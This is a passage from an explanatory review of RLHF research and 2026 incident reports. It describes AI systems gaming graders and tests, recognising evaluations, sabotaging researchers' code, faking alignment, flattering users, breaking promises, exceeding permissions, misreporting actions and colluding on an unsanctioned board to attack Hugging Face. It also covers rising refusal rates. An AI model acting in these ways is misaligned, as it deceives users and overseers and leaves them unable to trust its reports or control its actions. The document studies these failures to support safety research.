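| Instructions with several steps | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF scored higher than SFT on every set of new inputs, but also on familiar ones. If one model's score falls from 60% on familiar inputs to 45% on new ones, and another's falls from 40% to 25%, the first is better in both settings but has not generalised any better, because both lost 15 points. Measured by this drop, RLHF had a clear advantage only on instructions with several steps. Direct comparisons between the models' answers also suggested a small advantage for RLHF on AlpacaEval. The abstract's claim that RLHF generalises better than SFT is therefore stronger than the results, which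 Kirk and colleagues call mixed in their conclusion.

The hardest test is of interest because people often give chatbots requests unlike those in training. But the result comes from one set of generated instructions and one size of model. The RLHF models also tended to write longer answers, and a judge biased towards length would favour them. Kirk and colleagues checked that GPT-4's judgements were a good substitute for human ones, though human judges can also favour longer answers.

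Best-of-16, in which the reward model picks the best of 16 answers written by the SFT model, helps to explain the summarising result. The reward model matched human preferences on 75.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries and 71.6% of pairs of news summaries. People disagree more about the news summaries, so the reward model may judge them just as well. Best-of-16's performance still fell as much as SFT's on news articles, probably because the SFT model wrote worse candidates.

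*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) offers mathematical support for the idea that RLHF can generalise. It proves an upper bound on the gap between performance in training and on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a linear function of an answer's features and that the training data cover the important features well. An unfamiliar setting can easily break the second assumption, so the proof does not explain RLHF's advantage on the hardest test.

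### The loss of variety

Kirk and colleagues also measured how much the models' summaries varied. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The researchers counted distinct word sequences, compared the summaries by meaning and checked whether they contradicted each other.

When summarising the same post repeatedly, the RLHF model varied its wording and meaning much less than the SFT model. There was no meaningful difference in contradictions. The RLHF model's summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. This suggests that RLHF pulled the model towards a particular style whatever the input, which researchers call mode collapse.

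Across different posts, best-of-16 summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as SFT summaries. Best-of-16 also used a reward model, so the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF's summaries became more alike. Training the language model against the reward model must have contributed.

Kirk and colleagues found that increasing β made the summaries of each post less varied and also lowered their quality. According to the formula for the ideal policy, a higher β should have made the summaries more varied, because it keeps the model closer to the more varied SFT model. One possible explanation is that training never came close to the ideal policy, so the formula did not describe the trained model.

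A later paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its complete answers. It reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently, so "RLHF reduces variety" is too simple a description of the whole process. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, adds that RLHF can spoil a model's calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often it is right. Answers to which a model assigns 80% probability should be right about 80% of the time, but RLHF can raise that probability without making the answers right more often.

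Some researchers argue that the loss is built into the method. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) cites a paper by GX-Chen and colleagues, who describe RL with a KL penalty in their title as "designed to mode collapse". The example with answers A and B shows how this can happen at a low β, since even the best policy under the formula almost never gives B. This helps consistency if B is wrong, but is harmful if B is an equally valid answer that fewer people prefer.

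### When a higher score means a worse answer

The most serious weakness in RLHF is that the language model keeps changing while the reward model usually stays the same. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which longer answers are always better. The reward model may learn to reward length itself. RL then produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, and the score keeps rising even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen models trained in the InstructGPT setting write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

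Measuring this effect required far more judgements than the researchers could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which the researchers used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

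The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The researchers fitted a and b to each experiment. Roughly, a measures the initial benefit of optimisation and b measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Setting a to 1 and b to 0.5, purely as an illustration, gives the following results for RL:

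| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 9 | 81 | −0.89 |

A negative gold score means the model has become worse than before RL. Under the RL formula, this always happens once d passes about 2.7 times its value at the peak. A developer who looked only at the proxy score would not notice the decline.

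Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes of the gap. The first is noise. If the proxy score equals true quality plus random error, and quality and error vary by the same amount, only half of any increase in the score is real. Quality then rises more slowly than the score, but it should still rise. Noise therefore doesn't explain why quality eventually falls, which the researchers attribute mostly to answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained, as in the example of length.

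This need not conflict with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a reward model trained on Reddit summaries also judged news summaries well, because nobody had optimised those news summaries to score highly with that reward model. A reward model can score answers on a new subject accurately and still fail on answers that RL has selected for exploiting its mistakes. Tests on ordinary answers can therefore overstate its reliability.

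Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from RL than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Stopping training early would have had the same effect. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

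Collecting new comparisons during training may work better, since the formulas predict a large benefit from training a new reward model on the language model's latest answers. In the example above, going straight to a distance of 4 gives a gold score of 1.23. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 1, with a new reward model each time, would give 4 × 1.00 = 4. This assumes that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The prediction fits the earlier results on old answers, because in both cases training fails when the data no longer match what the model is doing.

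The experiment also leaves out mistakes in human feedback, because the gold model's judgements were correct by definition. In real RLHF, people can prefer an answer that only appears to be good. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. A reward model that matched people's judgements perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour.

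RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a more recent teaching resource, describes the same pattern in typical training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other tests peak and then decline. The lecture's examples of how a model can score well without being more helpful include writing long, confident-sounding answers and repeating rare tokens that trigger a flaw in the reward model. A developer can check for a bias towards length or confidence by giving the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in length or tone. If the scores differ, RL is likely to exploit the bias.

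### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that showed how reinforcement learning from human feedback can go wrong in a widely used product. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

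OpenAI's training combined several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the ratings probably increased sycophancy, because users can favour agreeable answers.

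Changing the weights of reward signals can reverse which behaviour is preferred, even if each signal's scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.71 to 0.62. If each has 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

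Penalties based on the same ratings could not correct this bias. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but a user may also give one to an accurate but unwelcome answer. Training would then penalise honesty. A flattering answer that nobody marked down would go unpenalised, like the undetected lie in the earlier example.

The tests before release did not catch the change. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on what users liked, as the new reward signal did, so it could miss much the same problems.

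OpenAI began the release on 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the model was clearly misbehaving, so the company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025). The company also promised to change the training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In a fuller account a few days later, it said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trials with users looked good.

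The case is good evidence that changes to reward signals can produce behaviour that ordinary tests miss, but weaker evidence about the effect of the user ratings. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the combination may have mattered more than any single change.

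### Good conduct in chat but not in agentic work

In the GPT-4o case, the tests did not measure the bad behaviour. A model can also pass a test that does measure bad behaviour, because the test resembles its safety training, and then misbehave in other situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports an example.

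The researchers took a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either by training it on synthetic documents that described the tricks or by mentioning them in a prompt. One trick was to make a program exit early in a way that the checker would count as success. They then trained the model with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training that were open to such cheating. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

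It also began to misbehave in ways the tasks had never rewarded. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a programming agent, it sometimes tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study. The flaw in scoring one kind of task affected the model's behaviour much more widely than goal misgeneralisation had affected the CoinRun agent, which ran past a coin.

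The researchers then applied RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts. The model behaved well in tests that resembled a chat, like its training, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks, where it had to use tools and work through several steps. A developer who tested it only in conversation could have concluded that the training had worked.

The three effective remedies included stopping the model from cheating, for example by fixing the tasks or penalising the tricks, and broadening the RLHF safety training to cover situations beyond ordinary chat.

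The most surprising remedy was inoculation prompting, which meant telling the model in its RL prompt that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that cheating no longer counted as breaking the rules, so rewarding it did not strengthen a general tendency to break them. Cheating earned the same scores whether or not the prompt allowed it, so the difference in behaviour must have come from the context in which the model earned its rewards, not from the balance of reward and penalty.

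The experiment does not show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work. Inoculation prompting also leaves the developer with a model that has learned to cheat. Preventing the cheating avoids that, but the developer has to find the flaws in the scoring before the model learns to exploit them.

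## Developers' reports on large training runs and released systems

Few researchers outside the big AI companies can afford to train a leading model, so most of the experiments described so far used smaller models or narrower tasks. The companies' reports fill part of this gap. Some describe controlled runs, in which a company trains two models that differ in one respect and compares them. Others describe incidents, in which a system did something it shouldn't have and people later tried to work out why. Incidents are much weaker evidence about causes, because there is no second model to show what different training would have produced.

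### Rewarding good conduct in 5% of training

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for cheating could make it misbehave far more widely. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used the company's models to study whether good conduct could spread in the same way.

They chose 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each of which tested one trait in one domain and came with criteria for grading the answer. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant mentioned earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim, avoids inventing citations and offers only claims that the user can check.

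The researchers trained one model with RL on data that was 5% these conversations and 95% OpenAI's standard data. They trained a baseline model from the same starting point, with the same amount of computation, on only the standard data. On new conversations of the same kind, covering seven of the traits, the baseline averaged 0.406 and the model trained on the mixture averaged 0.607.

The researchers also ran 53 tests that other people had designed for other purposes, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of them, where about half would be expected if the extra training had made no difference. Its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a standard correction for the differences that would look significant by luck across so many tests, the model was significantly better on 30 and significantly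 worse on three.

The researchers trained another model on the same conversations, but scored its answers for general helpfulness and for following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model scored on the traits improved significantly on seven. Because both models practised on the same difficult conversations, the difference must have come from what their answers were rewarded for.

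The study does not compare reward with penalty. Its criteria describe both what a good answer should do and which failures it should avoid, and the researchers did not train separate models on each kind of criterion.

### From health to other subjects

A stricter test of new settings used only health conversations for the special 5%, then tested the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. Some of the scores, on a scale where 1 is best, were:

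| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its step-by-step reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. The first is striking because a conversation about medicine contains no advice on what to do when a programming task can't be solved honestly. But its size may depend on how researchers measure cheating. In a separate check on impossible coding tasks, the model trained on all 12 domains misbehaved in 47.3% of cases, barely less often than the baseline (49.7%).

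The researchers also tried the reverse, removing every health and science conversation from the special data. The resulting model still beat the baseline on tests of health and mental health, by about as much as the model trained on every domain.

How new these settings were is debatable, because coding tasks and questions about turmeric look very different but honesty may help with both. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this, and propose that training strengthened a few broad tendencies that affect results on many tests. To look for these tendencies, they compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests. The tests do seem to have something in common, since a single underlying factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation, compared with the 15–21% they would expect by chance. But a model that did well on one test was only slightly more likely to do well on another, with an average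 correlation of 0.107.

### Resistance to pressure

Jagadeesh and colleagues then added instructions to the prompt that told the models to play a character who gives poor medical advice. Averaged over five tests of health and mental health, the baseline's score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. The baseline kept 36% of its ordinary score, and the trait-trained model kept 74%.

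When the prompt asked for careful medical advice instead, both models improved by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. The prompts for bad behaviour asked for it openly, unlike the distractors discussed earlier, which only sit beside the task. The result therefore doesn't show whether the training would also help a model ignore irrelevant text.

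Later training can also undo good behaviour. When the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the trait-trained model got worse at health questions, as expected, but its scores on three broader tests of alignment fell by only about 0.10 on average, compared with about 0.36 for a comparison model. However, the comparison model had received no RL, and the trait-trained model had received a great deal, 95% of it on standard data. The researchers point out that RL of any kind might have made the model's behaviour harder to change.

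### Doubts about the size of the effect

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. On the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. It also refused somewhat more often in everyday conversations, at 2.7% compared with 1.5%. Part of the increase may come from the model generalising too broadly, although refusing can be the right response on a test that asks for something harmful.

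To separate the two effects, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the models only on prompts that neither had refused. The trait-trained model did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.110. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits it had been trained on, and the average gain on the other 13 works out to 0.061. The gain was close to zero on two of the most relevant tests, which measured deceptive reasoning and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Refusals may account for much of the improvement on those two tests. They can't explain the gain on impossible coding tasks, where the trait-trained model refused less often than the baseline.

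The training also did no measurable harm to the model's abilities. The model scored 30.5% on a difficult programming benchmark, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. This is a surprisingly large gain from conversations about conduct, so part of the model's advantage may have been general competence or careful work. The published uncertainties cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, so they don't measure how much the results would change if OpenAI trained both models again.

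OpenAI designed the training, ran the tests and reported the results, and many of the tests are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat them. The researchers say further work is needed to isolate the sources of the effects. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite another way to teach conduct, from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026), in which documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour worked better in new situations than demonstrations alone. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, nobody has directly compared OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, which relies on a written constitution of values.

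### Whether a model acts for the sake of its score

A higher score is a good sign only if the model has learned the intended conduct. It may instead have learned to work out what earns a high score from its grader, meaning whatever scores its output, such as a reward model or a checking program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information the model has absorbed that affects its output. The definition does not require the model to receive or enjoy anything, so it is compatible with Turner's point that a trained model does not automatically pursue reward.

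Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. Likewise, the CoinRun agent's wrong goal was invisible while the coin stayed at the end of the level. To tell whether the model was seeking reward or doing what the developer wanted, Højmark and colleagues had to make it believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developer wanted.

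The researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and academic papers, and trained the model on them as if they were ordinary text. They did not just put the information in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise it as a test. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards single quotation marks in Python code, while OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. Python treats the two the same, so neither is better. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and what leadership wants. They never show a model acting on either, because the model being trained could copy that behaviour.

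A second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = rate of single quotes when the grader wants them − rate of single quotes when leadership wants them

If the first copy uses single quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. The gap would be negative if the model sided with leadership.

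The documents have to describe what both parties want. In early trials, when the documents described only one party's wishes, models often inferred that the others agreed. A model trying to please users might then have adopted the grader's style because it assumed that users liked it too.

The researchers compared odds instead of percentages when they averaged results across styles and tasks. A habit already present 90% of the time can rise by at most 10 percentage points, but moving from 90% to 98% raises the odds from 9 to 49.

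To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader.

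### Reward-seeking grew during training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in an RL run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferred style as training went on. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against leadership, the models' preference for one party over the other changed much less, so the trend was not due only to later models absorbing the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

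Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't complete its programming task without it. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and the other said the opposite. The share of cases in which the model broke its promise was:

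| Point in training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was already breaking most of its promises before it read any of the fictional documents, at a rate close to its later 87%, so the documents did not make an honest model lie. It stopped when it learned that the grader would reward it for keeping its promises. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap early in training and a large one late.

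Reward hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research had separately trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. For a simple choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' ways of cheating, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to cheat on particular tasks.

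The o3 results come from a single RL run, and from snapshots without the safety training that normally precedes a release, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Training on documents could also change a model in unintended ways, and the researchers did not check broadly for this. The growth during training is better supported than the size of any one gap, because the researchers used the same documents at every stage.

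If the finding holds more widely, it undermines the main remedy for goal misgeneralisation, which is to train on situations where the right and wrong goals earn different scores. Such training can't expose a reward-seeking model, because following the grader earns a full score in every training situation. If the grader makes a mistake, the reward-seeking model scores higher than one that does what the developer intended. Switching from rewards to penalties would not help, since both come from the same grader.

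### When a model recognises a test

Every test of a model's conduct rests on the assumption that the model would behave the same way outside the test. A capable model may notice signs of a test, such as an artificial dilemma or an obvious temptation, and behave well because it is being tested.

Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's wishes in the prompt and found examples in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the user and the grader as a test, and wrote its code the way the user wanted. An ordinary evaluation would count that as good behaviour. Because the researchers picked them by hand, the examples do not show how often this happens.

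Models can reason about how they will be graded without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which monitoring of the model's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned grading. Reading a model's written reasoning therefore cannot rule out that it has recognised a test.

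Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and in 20% of other cases. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. If further training changes only its ability to recognise tests, raising that share to 99%, the measured rate falls by more than half, to about 1.2%, although the model behaves no better in real use.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained models not to scheme. Højmark and colleagues report that this training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. One explanation is that such a model can earn the reward by behaving well whenever it expects grading, so training strengthens that habit instead of general honesty. Højmark and colleagues describe the evidence for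 this as preliminary.

This especially weakens results on new settings. A developer might change the subject, layout and task, but if the model can still tell it is in a test, the feature that controls its behaviour has stayed the same. The dogs that wore their collars in every chasing test posed the same problem.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, this mainly affects measurements of honesty, safety and other conduct in capable language models, including most of the tests that Jagadeesh and colleagues used. A model can't solve a mathematics problem just by noticing that it is in a test, although it could deliberately do worse. The CoinRun agents described earlier had no concept of a test.

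They addressed it by looking separately at 16 of their 53 tests, which used prompts from real use of OpenAI's products and so should look less artificial. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 14 of the 16, so its advantage was not confined to artificial tests. But its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, compared with about 11.5 on the other 37, as calculated from the published averages. Recognition of tests could explain some of this difference, or real conversations may seldom provoke serious misbehaviour, which would leave less to improve.

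When a model may have recognised a test, a bad result is more trustworthy than a good one, because it would be unwise to expect a model that misbehaved in the test to behave better when nobody is checking.

### Incidents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why, and describe this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

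According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 joined the attack. In a post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked.

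This looks like reward-seeking outside the laboratory. The agents put great effort into the process that would grade them, and ignored limits their developer had set. But the investigators had to infer the motive from records, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's beliefs about the scorer to see whether its behaviour would change, but nobody did this with these agents.

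The incident also doesn't show whether RL produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of such cases to determine whether particular RL runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Six days were enough to establish much of what happened, but the agents' training, the design of the test and the agents' ability to communicate could all have contributed to the behaviour.

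In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, in one case, agents found public information from a financial regulator and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The company paused training of its latest models within hours, for the second time in three months. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Cutting off internet access limits the harm a model can do during training, but does not by itself change what the model learns.

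A few days after the pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking first, and that in some tests it did not accurately report its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

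Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that the model had also improved, avoiding tasks less often. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could plausibly also make it more willing to exceed its permissions, much as the late o3 model broke promises in order to complete its work. OpenAI has not said that this happened. The case shows that internal tests can catch bad conduct before release, whereas no release test for GPT-4o measured sycophancy.

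### Why incidents do not give a rate or a cause

These incidents prove that serious failures occur in advanced systems, including some that no controlled experiment had set out to produce, but they don't show how often. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if the count is right, calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times the agents worked without incident. Eighty failures in 10,000 tasks would be 0.8%, whereas 80 in a billion would be fewer than one in ten million. The count also includes only failures that somebody noticed, so better monitoring would increase it even if the models' behaviour stayed the same, and a model that hid its actions well would reduce it.

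Finding a cause would take something closer to the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues. Investigators would need snapshots of the model from before and after a suspected part of its training, or a second model trained without that part, and would have to test each on the same task under the same conditions. Normally only the developer has these snapshots and models.

OpenAI has begun to give outsiders some of this access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. According to thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess, among other things, whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of an earlier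 promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to omit confidential evidence from its published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any omission affects its conclusions.
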